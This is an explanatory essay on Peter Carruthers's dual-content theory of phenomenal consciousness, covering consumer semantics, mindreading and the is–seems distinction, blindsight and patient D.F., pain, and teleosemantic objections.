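# Consumer semantics and the dual content of perceptual states

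## What are analog content, consumer semantics and mindreading?

Consumer semantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind about how mental states come to represent things. On these theories, what a state represents depends at least partly on how the systems that take it as input use it, or can use it. Peter Carruthers applied the idea to consciousness in *Phenomenal Consciousness* (2000). He argued that a perceptual state that represents red also comes to represent seeming red once a system for thinking about minds can use it, and that this second content makes the state conscious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* (2001, revised 2020), by 2017 he had replaced this view with a theory that doesn't include the second content. His change of mind does not settle whether the argument works, since it rests on premises about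 representation that other philosophers accept for their own reasons.

### What it is like to see a tomato

When a person looks at a ripe tomato, her visual system processes the light reaching her retinas and produces a perceptual state, or percept, that represents something red, round and within reach. There is also something it is like for her to be in that state. Philosophers call this property phenomenal consciousness, and they take the phrase "what it is like" from Thomas Nagel, who asked in 1974 what it is like to be a bat. The character of a state is what it is like specifically. Seeing a red tomato, for instance, differs in character from seeing a green one. A theory could explain why there is anything it is like to see the tomato without explaining why the experience has the character it does.

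Seeing may not require phenomenal consciousness, which means there may be nothing it is like for the subject to see. People with blindsight have lost part of the primary visual cortex and report that they see nothing in the matching region of the visual field. Yet they can guess well whether a grating there is horizontal or vertical, and their reaching is at least 80 per cent as accurate as normal, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A patient known as D.F., who has damage to both temporal lobes, performs at chance when asked which way a slot is tilted, but almost normally when she posts a letter through it. Most people conclude that some percepts guide movement without being phenomenally conscious. A few philosophers, including Michael Tye, have held instead that such percepts are phenomenally conscious but inaccessible to the subject.

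Representational theories try to explain the difference by what a state represents and the role it plays in the mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* describes a hoped-for reduction in two steps. The first explains consciousness as a kind of representation, and the second explains representation in physical terms, for instance through the causal links between tomatoes and brain states. John Searle and others argue that genuine representation presupposes consciousness, and if they are right, the first step is circular.

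Carruthers also wants a theory of consciousness to explain the feel of seeing red, not just correlate consciousness with a certain kind of state. *HOP over FOR, HOT theory* compares this with the reduction of water to H2O, which is a good reduction because facts about H2O explain why water is colourless and why it boils at 100 degrees.

Carruthers's rivals disagree about what the percept of the tomato needs in order to be conscious. First-order theorists such as Fred Dretske and Tye say it needs fine-grained content about the tomato that is positioned to feed into thought and decision-making. David Armstrong held, as William Lycan once did, that an inner sense scans the percept and produces a second, perception-like state that represents the experience of red. David Rosenthal requires an actual thought that one is seeing red, usually unconscious and not reached by conscious inference. Carruthers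 also appeals to higher-order thought, meaning thought about mental states, but he requires only that the percept be available to such thought.

### Analog content

The tomato has a specific shade. If a slightly more orange tomato is next to it, the woman sees the difference at once. But if both are taken away and one is brought back an hour later, she may well be unable to tell which it is. She has the concept *red*, and perhaps *scarlet*, but no concept of that exact shade that she could use later.

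Carruthers calls content of this sort analog. Pérez (2008), in *Why Should Our Mind-Reading Abilities Be Involved in the Explanation*, quotes Carruthers's 2005 definition, on which analog contents have "a finer grain than any concepts that the subject can possess and recall". Content is nonconceptual, by contrast, if it exists independently of any concepts the subject has. A percept can therefore be analog and still partly conceptual. Someone who has learned tomato varieties may see a tomato *as* a San Marzano, so that a concept shapes her percept, while the shade she sees is still finer-grained than any of her colour concepts. Carruthers prefers the weaker notion, analog content, because it leaves open how much concepts shape perception.

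Carruthers's *Phenomenal concepts and higher-order experiences* adds that all nonconceptual content is analog, but not all analog content is nonconceptual. The first claim is doubtful as the definitions stand, because a crude detector of light and dark might not depend on its owner's concepts and still draw no distinction finer than the concepts *light* and *dark*. Tye, in an essay on nonconceptual content, lists fineness of grain and nonconceptual content as separate claims and says their connection is still unclear. Pérez also complains that Carruthers never clearly separates analog content from digital. Carruthers's argument doesn't need an answer to either point as long as perception is finer than recallable concepts, which the case of the two tomatoes makes plausible.

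The percept's analog content about the tomato (this red, this roundness, at this distance) is its world content. World content can also be about the body, as when a pain in the thumb represents something going on in the thumb.

The woman also has concepts for what she sees. A recognitional concept is one that a person applies directly on encountering its object, without inferring from a description. She applies *red* to the tomato this way, but she needs other knowledge to apply *the variety my neighbour grows*. Carruthers thinks that people also have recognitional concepts of their experiences, so when she sees the tomato she can think "that experience again" as directly as she thinks "red". He thinks some of these concepts are *purely* recognitional, meaning that a person can have them just by being able to recognise the state when it occurs, without even having the concept *experience*.

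### Vehicles, inputs and consumers

A representation has a vehicle and a content. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that does the representing, here a pattern of activity in the woman's visual system. The content is what the vehicle represents, here a red, round thing. The pattern is not itself red, just as the word "red" printed in black ink is not red.

The same kind of vehicle can carry different contents in different settings. The letters g-i-f-t mean a present in English and poison in German, and their shape doesn't determine which. Vehicles also differ in format. On Tye's view, as Pérez summarises it, experiences represent in the way maps or matrices do, and beliefs in the way sentences do. The distinction between vehicle and content matters here because Armstrong's and Lycan's accounts require two vehicles for consciously seeing the tomato, the percept and the inner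 sense's representation of it, whereas Carruthers's account requires one vehicle with two contents.

According to input-side semantics, a vehicle's content depends only on its causes or on the conditions with which it covaries. On this view, the woman's percept represents red because red surfaces reliably cause it. Dretske and Jerry Fodor developed theories of this kind. Tye's account of perceptual content, which appeals to covariation under optimal conditions, is another.

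According to consumer semantics, the content of a percept also depends at least partly on what the systems that use it do with it or are apt to do with it. Carruthers, in *Conscious experience versus conscious thought*, explains the term by picturing the mind as a stream that runs from sensory stimulation down to action. Perceptual systems lie upstream and build representations. The consumers lie further down and use those representations in inference, judgement or action. In the kitchen, one consumer forms the belief that the tomato is ripe and another works out how to get it into the salad. Even if the woman just stands there and looks, her percept has the content it has partly because of what she is ready to think and do.

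A theory of perceptual content might need to include consumers because covariation alone gives no reason to say that the percept represents the tomato's colour and not the state of the woman's retina. Carruthers points out in *Dispositionalist higher-order thought theory (2)*, a chapter of the 2000 book, that the percept covaries with red surfaces but also with some complex property of the retina, since light has to pass through the eye to have any effect. Adding "under optimal conditions" doesn't obviously help, because both correlations hold then. Carruthers's answer is that the percept lets the woman direct thought and action at the surface of the tomato, but not at her own retina.

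This is a good objection to a theory that bases content only on covariation, but it doesn't prove that consumers are what the theory is missing. A defender of input-side semantics might reply that the woman sees the same red in daylight and in lamplight, although the retinal patterns differ greatly, and that the surface is the simplest thing the percept tracks across all of them. Carruthers can reply that his retinal property is complex enough to cover every such pattern, and then the dispute is about whether simplicity may decide content. In any case, consumer semantics is defined modestly enough that a theorist can accept it while holding that causes settle much of a percept's content and consumers settle the rest.

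Consumer semantics has two main branches. According to teleosemantics, which Ruth Millikan and David Papineau defend, a state's content is fixed by functions that natural selection or some other history has given to the state or to the systems around it. According to inferential-role semantics, which Brian Loar, Ned Block and Christopher Peacocke have defended in different forms, content is fixed by the judgements and inferences that a state is apt to produce, whatever their history. Carruthers counts all of teleosemantics as consumer semantics. This is too broad, because only some versions explain content mainly by the function of the system that uses the state, while others appeal mainly to the function of the system that produces it.

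### Mindreading and the is–seems distinction

One possible consumer of the tomato percept is the mindreading system, the capacity to attribute mental states to oneself and others, which psychologists also call theory of mind. The word "system" leaves open whether it is a specialised module or part of general intelligence. A person uses it when she judges that a guest has not noticed the tomato, and when she judges that the tomato looks red to her.

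Carruthers's account requires a mindreading system that includes either the is–seems distinction (the understanding that how a thing appears can differ from how it is) or an understanding of experience as a subjective state. For example, a ripe tomato looks almost black under a green lamp, but an adult judges that it looks black and is red.

Small children may not be able to do this, even though they know a good deal about seeing. Carruthers relies on the developmental psychologists Henry Wellman and Josef Perner, who divide the development of mindreading into stages. On their account, children from about 18 months to 3 years can follow another person's line of sight and work out what that person will not know. A child at this stage can tell that her father, with his back to the table, doesn't know about the tomato. But she thinks of seeing as simple contact with a thing, which gives the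 viewer all the knowledge she herself has about it. She doesn't yet understand that seeing can mislead, or that someone can see only some aspects of an object.

The standard test for the later stage is the appearance–reality task, which goes back to *Development of the appearance–reality distinction* (Flavell, Flavell and Green, 1983). As Moll and Tomasello (2011) describe it, preschool children saw an object that looked like a rock, then handled it and found that it was a sponge. The experimenters then asked what the object looked like and what it really and truly was. Most children between 4 and 5 said that it looked like a rock but was a sponge. The vast majority of 3-year-olds said that it was a sponge and looked like one.

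One version of the appearance–reality task uses colour, which makes it closer to the tomato example. As *What Do Transitive Inference and Class Inclusion Have in Common?* describes it, the experimenter pours white milk into a glass with a red filter around it, then asks whether the milk looks red or white right now and which colour it really is. The reported results combine appearance–reality tasks with an equal number of false-belief tasks, in which the child has to say where a boy will look for a puppy when he is wrong about where it is. One of 16 three-year-olds passed, compared with 7 of 16 four-year-olds and 12 of 16 five-year-olds. These figures show the trend with age but don't give a pass rate for colour alone.

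Carruthers dated the change to between ages 3 and 4 and added that there may be good reason to put it considerably earlier. His date is, if anything, early by the standard tests, since Moll and Meltzoff (2011) place success on both appearance–reality and false-belief tasks at 4 to 5 years.

Failure on the test may not show a lack of understanding. *Understanding violations of Gricean maxims in preschoolers and adults* reports the psychologist Michael Siegal's suggestion that two such similar questions in a row may confuse young children about what the adult wants to know. *Do children really confuse appearance and reality?* also challenges the usual explanation that the children's concepts are inflexible. False-belief tests raise a similar problem. In work that *Discrimination of False Response from Object Reality in False Belief Test* reviews, 2-year-olds adjust their behaviour to what a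 parent knows about where a toy is, yet children of 2 and 3 often answer the test question according to where the object really is. They do better when the real object is absent.

The most useful evidence on appearances comes from the two experiments in Moll and Tomasello's *Three-year-olds understand appearance and reality*. In one, 3-year-olds had two objects to choose from, and an adult asked them for either the real thing or the one that only looked like it. They mostly chose correctly. In the other, they had a single deceptive object, such as an eraser that looked like chocolate, and had to show what it looked like and what it was by picking a chocolate bar or an ordinary eraser. They mostly failed, even though they could answer by pointing instead of speaking.

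Carruthers's suspicion about the ages has support for the easier skill, since three-year-olds can sort real things from lookalikes. But his argument needs something closer to the harder skill, because a single percept of a tomato under the green lamp has to support both "it looks black" and "it is red". The evidence still points to 4 or 5 as the age when children can do that. If a percept gains a second content from a mindreading system that grasps the is–seems distinction, a child's percepts of tomatoes cannot have that content until the child's mindreading system grasps the distinction.

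## What does dual-content theory claim?

Dual-content theory claims that the woman's percept of the tomato is phenomenally conscious because it has two contents at once, red and seems red. In chapter 9 of *Phenomenal Consciousness*, Carruthers argues for this from an account of where percepts go after the visual system produces them and which other systems can use them there.

### Store C and its consumers

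Perceptual systems pass their output to at least two short-term memory stores, which Carruthers labels C (for conscious) and N (for non-conscious). Percepts in N guide the fine detail of movement, such as how wide the hand opens as it reaches for the tomato. Percepts in C are available to the systems used for thinking, including several that form beliefs, one that works out what to do, and the mindreading system.

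Carruthers puts no particular limit on how much C can hold. It can include the whole kitchen, in more detail than the woman could describe. Her mindreading system must be able to produce a thought about any part of it if the occasion arises, but it doesn't have to produce one about every part.

Suppose her mindreading system is still that of a two-year-old. Her percept represents something red and round, and she can think "this is red" or, comparing two tomatoes, "this is different from that". Nothing in C represents an experience yet. Then her mindreading system acquires the is–seems distinction. Carruthers thinks the next step is trivial: wherever she had a recognitional concept such as *red*, she can now have *seems red*, and wherever she could tell two shades apart, she can now think that one seems different from the other. She doesn't need any new way of detecting things, because the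 percept that prompts "red" can also prompt "seems red".

According to consumer semantics, the percept comes to represent the experience as well as the tomato because one consumer can now use it to make judgements about experience. It keeps its world content because the older consumers still use it as before.

The woman may spend all afternoon in the kitchen without once thinking about her experiences. Her percepts still carry seeming content, because the mindreading system is ready to use them. Carruthers needs this point because it may seem odd to explain a percept's actual feel by thoughts that never occur. He answers that the content is actual even though the thoughts are merely possible, just as her percept actually represents the surface of the tomato while she does nothing about it.

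He also claims that the change affects every percept in C, including percepts of shades for which she has no concept. She needs only a general understanding that experience is subjective and a few recognitional concepts of experience for each sense. Similarly, he says, a few concepts of surfaces, or some behaviour directed at surfaces, are enough to make all of a person's visual states represent outer objects rather than her retinas.

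This is a large step, because *seems red* is much coarser than the shade the woman sees, and it isn't obvious how a coarse concept could give a percept a fine-grained second content. Carruthers can reply that she could also form a new recognitional concept for how any particular shade looks to her, and that there is no limit to how many of these concepts she could form.

### A white wall under red light

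According to Carruthers, someone who has the concept *seems red* knows that whenever her experience prompts the judgement "red", the judgement "seems red" is also appropriate, on the same grounds. She also knows that "seems red" is still appropriate when something, such as odd lighting, has blocked her disposition to judge "red".

Suppose the woman sees a white wall lit only by a red lamp. Her percept represents a red wall. She hasn't noticed the lamp, so she wrongly judges that the wall is red. By the first condition, she can also correctly judge that the wall seems red. Both judgements rest on the same percept.

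Then she notices the lamp. She stops judging that the wall is red and concludes that it is probably white, although it looks the same as before. "It seems red" still applies under the second condition.

If she knew only the first condition, she would be ready to say "seems red" exactly when she was ready to say "red", and the two expressions might mean the same thing to her. The second condition distinguishes them and shows why Carruthers requires a grasp of the is–seems distinction. A small child who hears about the lamp and simply switches from "red" to "white" has no further use in thought for a percept she no longer believes.

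However, a first-order theorist can accept everything in this example. She can say that the percept represents only a red wall, and that the woman uses it to judge how the wall seems. The two conditions specify which concept the mindreading system must have. To conclude that the percept itself takes on a second content, Carruthers needs a version of consumer semantics on which this use helps to fix content.

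At first, *seems red* is tied to *red*, because the woman thinks of the state as one that red things normally cause. But she can drop that connection and simply think "this experience", which is a purely recognitional concept. She can then wonder whether other people have this experience when they look at tomatoes, or imagine a zombie, a being that perceives red things as she does but has no such experience. Carruthers holds that purely recognitional concepts of experience can only develop later, because there is no seeming content to recognise until the mindreading system has a theory of experience. He doesn't think a third layer of content follows, since people have no recognitional concept of a seeming of a seeming.

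Carruthers uses these concepts to explain why people find it so easy to doubt theories like his. He imagines someone called Mary, who has learned to sort very young chicks into As and Bs by handling them. The As are male, but Mary doesn't know this, or how she tells them apart. If someone asks her whether a chick could be physically identical to an A but be a B, she should say she can conceive of it. But she would be wrong to conclude that being an A is not a physical property. In the same way, Carruthers says, people can conceive of a being with dual-content percepts and no phenomenal consciousness, although no such being is possible.

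This is a good reply to anyone who argues from what is conceivable to what is possible, but it doesn't give a positive reason to think that "this experience" picks out dual content. Carruthers bases that claim on what the second content would explain.

### What the second content is meant to explain

Any percept gives its owner a subjective view of the world. The woman sees the tomato from one side and in the colours that human eyes can distinguish, while an animal with different eyes would pick up different features of it. Carruthers calls this worldly subjectivity, and unconscious percepts have it too. He thinks that phenomenal consciousness also involves experiential subjectivity, meaning that the woman's experience of the tomato also appears to her in a certain way. World content accounts for worldly subjectivity, and seeming content is meant to account for experiential subjectivity.

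This distinction is not neutral evidence for the theory, because a first-order theorist can reply that what it is like to see the tomato is just how the tomato looks. If so, there is no second kind of subjectivity to explain.

The second content is also meant to explain why seeing red feels different from seeing green. One percept carries the content *seems red* and the other carries *seems green*. Carruthers objects that Rosenthal's theory has trouble explaining this difference, because a thought that one is seeing red differs from a thought that one is seeing green only because red differs from green, and that difference already exists between unconscious percepts. The objection might seem to apply to Carruthers too, since he says that each seeming content precisely mirrors the world content of the same percept. He could reply that on his account the fine-grained difference occurs a second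 time, in how the two percepts represent themselves, and that unconscious percepts lack this second difference. A conscious percept would then have a character because of its seeming content, and its world content would determine which character it has.

Carruthers admits that his theory can't explain why red strikes people as warm and green as cool. He guesses that people have inborn associations between red and fire and between green and shade. If so, these impressions would be an effect of ordinary first-order consumers.

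Carruthers also wants to explain transparency. If the woman tries to concentrate on her experience of red, she finds only the redness of the tomato. He argues that a separate inner sense would probably add features of its own, as the outer senses do. On his account, a single state carries both contents and one mirrors the other, so attending to the state means attending to redness either way.

Dual-content theory is therefore compatible with transparency, but so is the simpler theory that the percept has only world content. If the woman finds only redness when she attends to her experience, she can't check by introspection whether her percept has a second content. So Carruthers needs other support for much of his case, and he looks for it in the contrast between conscious and unconscious perception.

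### Blindsight and D.F.

In Carruthers's most familiar example, a driver "comes to" after several miles of daydreaming. He must have seen the road, or he would have crashed, yet he seems not to have been conscious of it. Carruthers grants that the driver's percepts may have been phenomenally conscious, perhaps at the edge of his attention or immediately forgotten. Carruthers finds this much harder to believe about blindsight or D.F.

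In 1988, carbon monoxide from a badly vented water heater nearly killed D.F. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014), in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*, describe how she lost the ability to recognise objects by shape, while her colour and texture vision stayed relatively intact. She can't tell a square block from a rectangular one of the same area. But when she reaches for one, the gap between her finger and thumb adjusts to its width before she touches it.

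Milner (2017), in *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?*, adds two details about the woman who could post a card through a slot but couldn't report its tilt. Video recordings showed her hand turning the right way as soon as it set off towards the slot. In a later experiment, she tried to match the slot's angle by turning a plaque while keeping her arm still. She failed, although she could post the same plaque accurately, so her problem was not just putting the angle into words.

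Goodale and Milner proposed in 1992 that the brain has two main visual pathways. The ventral stream runs to the lower temporal lobe and supports recognition and conscious perception. The dorsal stream runs to the back of the parietal lobe and guides action. Carruthers's two stores fit this proposal closely, since the ventral stream would supply C and the dorsal stream N. On his account, the percept that guides D.F.'s hand to the slot has no mindreading system among its consumers, so it has no seeming content and there is nothing it is like for her to have it.

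First-order theorists also have an explanation, that the percept is unconscious because it isn't available for belief and planning. Carruthers objects that this leaves unclear why a percept of green that is unconscious while it only guides a hand should become conscious when it can lead to the thought "that one is green." He claims that his theory can explain the change, because availability to the mindreading system gives the percept a new content, which is about experience.

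D.F.'s case doesn't show which of these explanations is right. In a healthy adult, the percepts in C are available for belief, planning and mindreading, and D.F. seems to have lost all of these uses of visual shape together. It would be more informative to study someone whose percepts were available for belief and planning but not for mindreading, and find out whether those percepts were phenomenally conscious. Young children and many animals may well be in this position, but they can't report whether their percepts are conscious, and their behaviour may not show it either.

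In *Why the question of animal consciousness might not matter very much*, Carruthers compares a monkey and a woman who both pick a red fruit because they see that it is red, take red as a sign of ripeness and want ripe fruit. The woman would probably have made the same choice if her percept had lacked seeming content. Carruthers concludes that phenomenal consciousness "might be almost epiphenomenal" in human thinking, meaning it might make almost no difference to what people do. On his theory, monkeys probably lack phenomenal consciousness. His theory is therefore hard to test by watching what animals choose, and the argument from unconscious vision depends on whether seeming content explains feel better than availability to thought does.

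Alex Byrne raised the problem of what would happen if a second mindreading system monitored the percepts that guide the hand. Those percepts would then have both contents, although the person couldn't report them or use them in planning. Carruthers accepts that they would be phenomenally conscious, but says such a system is very unlikely to exist, because as far as anyone knows the capacity for higher-order thought has evolved only once. This brings him closer to Tye, who suggested that blindsight percepts might be conscious but inaccessible. Carruthers finds that suggestion very hard to believe, and says that his own theory, unlike Tye's, can specify when inaccessible conscious states would occur.

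### What later research has disputed

Carruthers describes D.F.'s damage as limited to her temporal lobes. Whitwell and colleagues report that the main damage is in the lateral occipital cortex, a ventral-stream area that helps with object recognition, and that most of the temporal cortex is intact. A greater difficulty for the original account is that she also has damage to the dorsal stream on both sides, which has grown since her first brain scan. The part of the dorsal stream most closely associated with grasping still responds strongly when she picks things up.

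Her actions are also less normal than they first appeared. Himmelbach and colleagues compared her earlier results with those of 20 new volunteers of her age and found that she posted the card slightly but significantly worse. Whitwell and colleagues found a modest deficit in how well her grip matches the width of blocks. But her estimates of width remained at chance, so there was still a large gap between what she could do and what she could report.

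Schenk raised a more serious challenge. He used a mirror to show D.F. an object while she reached behind the mirror and found nothing there, and her grip no longer matched the object's width. Schenk concluded that she normally makes up for her poor vision by using what she has felt in earlier grasps. Whitwell and colleagues replied that reaching for nothing is a kind of pretending, and that D.F. can't pretend to grasp a shape she doesn't perceive. They repeated the experiment with a block of constant width behind the mirror, while varying the width of the visible block. She could no longer learn the visible block's width by touch, but her grip still matched it. This is good evidence against Schenk's explanation, though two of the paper's three authors first proposed the two visual pathways.

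Schenk also offered a different way of dividing D.F.'s abilities, which *Sharing the World* describes. D.F. did well when a task depended on where something was in relation to her hand, such as saying which of two dots was nearer her finger, and badly when it depended on where something was in relation to another object. This was true of perceptual tasks as well as movements. If Schenk is right, the difference between what D.F. can and can't do with vision isn't the difference between guiding movement and informing thought.

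D.F.'s dorsal stream can do only a limited amount without help. Milner reports that she could post a T-shaped object through a T-shaped hole on only about half of the trials, and that her errors were almost always of about 90 degrees. When experimenters removed an object and asked her to reach as though it were still there, her grip was unrelated to its width after only two seconds, whereas healthy people could still match their grip to the width after 30. Milner takes such results to show that the two streams normally exchange information. *Differential affection of the visual information sub-streams in a patient* adds that the model is based on a few individuals, mostly D.F.

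Carruthers needs some percepts to guide behaviour without the person being aware of them, but he doesn't need two completely separate pathways. D.F.'s grasping still seems to be an example of such guidance, and blindsight provides another. Whitwell and colleagues mention a young woman with damage to the primary visual cortex on one side who adjusted her hand to the width of objects that she couldn't perceive.

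Schenk's finding about the dots is harder for Carruthers to accommodate. If information about where things are relative to the hand can also inform a judgement, C and N may not be two stores with separate consumers, at least for that kind of information. Unconscious percepts would still exist, but Carruthers couldn't assume that the anatomy of the two streams explains which percepts are unconscious.

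### Pain

Pain has no obvious counterpart to the red lamp. If the woman burns her thumb on a pan and it seems to her that her thumb hurts, then it does hurt. People don't ordinarily distinguish between being in pain and seeming to be in pain. If percepts could gain a second content only through the is–seems distinction, it would be hard to see how pains could be phenomenally conscious, yet they are among the clearest examples of phenomenally conscious states.

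Carruthers considers the reply that pains can mislead. Someone who has lost a foot may still feel pain in it, and a problem in one part of the body may cause pain in another. He agrees that such pains misrepresent the body, but he doesn't rely on them for his argument, because many people never hear of them and it would be implausible to say that these people have no conscious pains.

He appeals to privileged access instead. At first, a child applies *hurt* to her thumb much as she applies *red* to a tomato. Later she learns that anyone in the room can see the red of the tomato, but only she can feel the pain in her thumb. She can then form a concept of *feeling pain*, her own special relation to the pain. Once her mindreading system can apply this concept, her percept of the pain represents the feeling as well as the state of her thumb.

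Carruthers thinks the colour and pain cases have a common basis. In both, the child has learned that she has access to her own states that other people lack. With colours, she also knows that seeing is a causal process that can go wrong, so she has a use for the is–seems distinction, but she has no comparable theory of how she feels pain.

But the second condition for *seems red* has no parallel in the woman's own pains, since nothing would lead her to withdraw "my thumb hurts" while continuing to judge "I feel pain in my thumb". She applies the concept of pain without the concept of feeling pain only when she thinks about other people, for example when she believes that her neighbour's tooth hurts but doesn't feel it. Carruthers allows that ordinary people may not have separate concepts of pain and feeling pain, and suggests that their single concept gains a second-order aspect. This makes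 it harder to say what the mindreading system can do with a percept of pain that simpler consumers can't.

Carruthers knew of no evidence about whether children grasp privileged access before or after the is–seems distinction. He accepts that a child's experiences of colour might become phenomenally conscious before her pains do, or the other way round. His theory also implies that there is nothing it is like for a baby to be in pain if she understands neither privileged access nor the is–seems distinction. Her percept could still make her cry and pull her hand away. Carruthers discusses a similar implication for animals, and argues that sympathy for them may not have to depend on whether their pains are phenomenally conscious. That may answer the moral worry about babies, but many people will find it easier to believe that the theory is wrong than that a baby's pain feels like nothing.

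## Can evolved function give a percept a seeming content?

Carruthers says that percepts gain a second content if either main branch of consumer semantics is true. Teleosemantics is the natural branch to try first, since he takes the word "consumer" from Ruth Millikan. She and David Papineau each published a teleosemantic theory in 1984. Both theories base content on what a representation did for the ancestors of the creatures that have it, so a percept can represent seeming red only if it has the right history.

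### How a consumer's success fixes content

Here, a trait's function is an effect that explains why natural selection preserved the trait. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so pumping is the heart's function. A diseased heart has this function even if it can't perform it. Teleosemantics uses the same difference between having a function and performing it to explain how a representation can be false.

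Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates the theory with vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The monkey that calls is the producer, and the monkeys that hear it are the consumers. When they hear the eagle alarm, they look up. Looking up helps only if there is an eagle, so the call means *eagle*, even if clouds and aeroplanes cause most of the calls. The producer and the consumer can also be two systems in one brain, such as the visual system and the motor system.

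Papineau puts this in a general form. A consumer responds to a representation R with some behaviour B, and the consumer's function is to achieve an end E. R then represents C, the condition that ensures B brings about E. In the monkeys' case, R is the call, B is looking up, E is escape and C is the presence of an eagle.

In "Biosemantics" (1989), Millikan defines a representation's content by the past occasions on which consumers of a given type helped their owners. The content is what the representation had to correspond to on those occasions for the consumers to succeed.

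### The frog and the fly

The standard test case is a frog that snaps at anything small, dark and moving, including specks of dirt. A state of the frog's brain triggers the snap, which helped ancestral frogs only when food was in front of them. Millikan concludes that the state represents frog food, and that a frog that snaps at dirt has made a mistake.

Jerry Fodor objected that the frog could just as well have evolved to detect small, dark, moving things, since a healthy frog snaps at all of them. Papineau replies that the state's content depends on the condition that makes snapping succeed, not on what causes the snapping. But success has several stages, from catching the fly to swallowing it, digesting it and eventually reproducing. It isn't obvious why the state should represent a fly and not something that fills the stomach, or even something that increases the number of offspring.

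Papineau answers that each part of an animal has a specific function, the most immediate effect it contributes. If the frog's heart pumps well but its lungs fail, the heart has still done its job. Similarly, the prey-catching system has done its job once it catches a fly, even if the frog then can't swallow. The state that guides this system therefore represents a flying insect.

The frog also needed oxygen and gravity whenever it fed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Millikan can exclude these from the percept's content because she counts only conditions that vary with the representation.

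### The surface and the retina

Carruthers argues that covariation can't determine whether the percept represents the tomato's surface or the woman's retina. This argument has a teleosemantic form. Suppose she reaches for the tomato. If there were no tomato and a projector put her retina in the state a tomato would cause, she would grasp at air. If the tomato were there and a fluke in her brain produced the percept without the retinal state, she would still get the tomato. Her reach succeeds because of the tomato, so the percept represents the tomato.

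The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to doubt that Millikan's version has this result. A frog can't eat a fly that it doesn't detect, and it normally detects flies through reflected light and retinal images, so these also help explain why ancestral frogs succeeded. Papineau's version seems to avoid this problem, because once the frog has begun to snap, its retinal image does nothing more to put a fly in its mouth. Consumers can therefore do what Carruthers wants them to do for world content.

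### Deriving the second content

Unlike the prey-catching system, the mindreading system responds to percepts with thoughts instead of movements. Papineau allows for consumers like this. Some parts of the visual system detect edges, and others use their output to represent whole objects. The edge detector's output represents edges because the later system uses it in a way that works only if there are edges. A percept's content could likewise depend on the condition under which the mindreading system's thoughts are correct.

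This condition might be that there is something red, or that the subject is seeing red, in the loose sense in which someone can "see red" when nothing red is there. Suppose the woman judges that her guest has noticed the tomato. Her mindreading system combines the tomato's location with the direction of the guest's gaze. If there is no tomato, the judgement is wrong. The percept helps with this judgement only when there is something red, so it gains no new content.

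Judgements about her own experience, however, can be correct even when things are not as they look. When the white wall is under the red lamp, "it looks red to me" is correct although nothing red is there. An ancestor might have benefited from a similar judgement. If a fruit looked ripe to her at sunset, and she understood that it might only look ripe, she could wait until morning to pick it. Her judgement about how the fruit looked would be correct whether or not the fruit was ripe.

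The case for seeming content can then go as follows:

1. The woman's percept of red is available to her mindreading system.
2. One function of that system is to produce correct judgements about her own experiences.
3. The judgement "it seems red to me" is correct when she is seeing red, whether or not anything is red.
4. Her seeing red is therefore the condition that ensures that the system succeeds when it makes this judgement.
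5. Her percept therefore represents that she is seeing red.

The percept could keep its world content, since Papineau accepts that one item can have two functions. Large earlobes might help an animal both to hear and to control its temperature, and an inflated belief about one's social status might both guide action and boost confidence. But a second function doesn't always bring a second content. The boost to confidence doesn't depend on the belief being true, so it gives the belief no further truth condition. For the percept to gain a second content, the mindreading system would have to use it in a way that succeeds only under a particular condition, which it does according to step 2.

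### Mindreading may have evolved for other people

Carruthers himself gives a reason to doubt step 2. He thinks higher-order thought evolved to deal with the demands of social life, and he mentions the idea that its benefits were partly "Machiavellian", in that it helped people outwit each other. A system that evolved for this purpose would use percepts mainly to find out what is there for other people to see. Its use on the woman's own percepts could be a by-product, like the thumping of the heart, in which case step 2 would be false.

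One response is that self-attribution brought benefits of its own, as in the fruit example. These benefits needn't go back to the origin of mindreading, since some philosophers hold that a trait's function depends on recent selection. But Carruthers also says that phenomenal consciousness might make almost no difference to what people do. The less difference seeming content makes to behaviour, the less reason we have to think that natural selection favoured using percepts in this way.

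Millikan's idea of derived functions offers another response. A chameleon's camouflage system has the function of matching the skin to whatever is behind the animal. When a chameleon sits on a branch whose shade of brown no chameleon has matched before, its new skin colour has the derived function of matching that branch. Perhaps the mindreading system has the function of matching the thoughts it produces to the experiences of the person it is used on. When the woman uses it on herself, the thought "it looks red to me" would then have the derived function of matching her own experience, even if self-attribution never helped her ancestors.

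This is a promising account of the thought, but it doesn't obviously apply to the percept. The thought corresponds to the chameleon's skin, which changes to match something. The percept corresponds to the branch, and the chameleon's skin doesn't give the branch a function.

### Vision may not serve mindreading

On Millikan's theory, producers and consumers evolve to suit each other. Colour vision is far older than mindreading, so it can't have originally evolved to supply a mindreading system, though it could have adapted to do so later. The best evidence of this would be a feature of percepts that helps people judge their own experiences but doesn't help them act or form ordinary beliefs about the world. Carruthers doesn't identify such a feature. He says that dual content "comes for free" once percepts are available to the mindreading system, but on a teleosemantic theory availability isn't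 enough to give percepts this second content.

A strict consumer theorist might reply that the producer doesn't matter. Millikan wrote in 1989 that how a representation comes about is irrelevant to its content. Papineau's general form, however, gives the producer the function of producing R when C obtains. For seeming content, this would mean that the visual system has the function of producing a percept of red when the woman is seeing red. But she is seeing red only because her visual system has produced that percept, so the system couldn't get this wrong. This also raises the question of whether a seeming content could ever be false.

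A defender could say that the visual system's function is just to supply percepts to the mindreading system, which does the rest. That is a reasonable description of how the two might work together, but it makes the percept something that the mindreading system detects, and a thing doesn't represent itself just because another system detects it.

### A consumer without a history

Imagine the first person whose mindreading system could distinguish how things seem from how they are. No earlier system of that kind had helped anyone. On the teleosemantic version of dual-content theory, her percepts therefore had no seeming content, and there was nothing it was like for her to see. On the same theory, her descendants' percepts did have it an unknown number of generations later, even if their brains worked exactly as hers had.

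If Carruthers is right that the mindreading system matures as part of normal development, modern children don't face the same delay, because they inherit a system that already has a function. If children instead have to learn the is–seems distinction, its function might come from learning. Papineau counts some learning as a kind of selection, because it preserves responses that have worked. But a child's first use of the distinction would come before any such success, so its function would have to come from somewhere else or arrive later.

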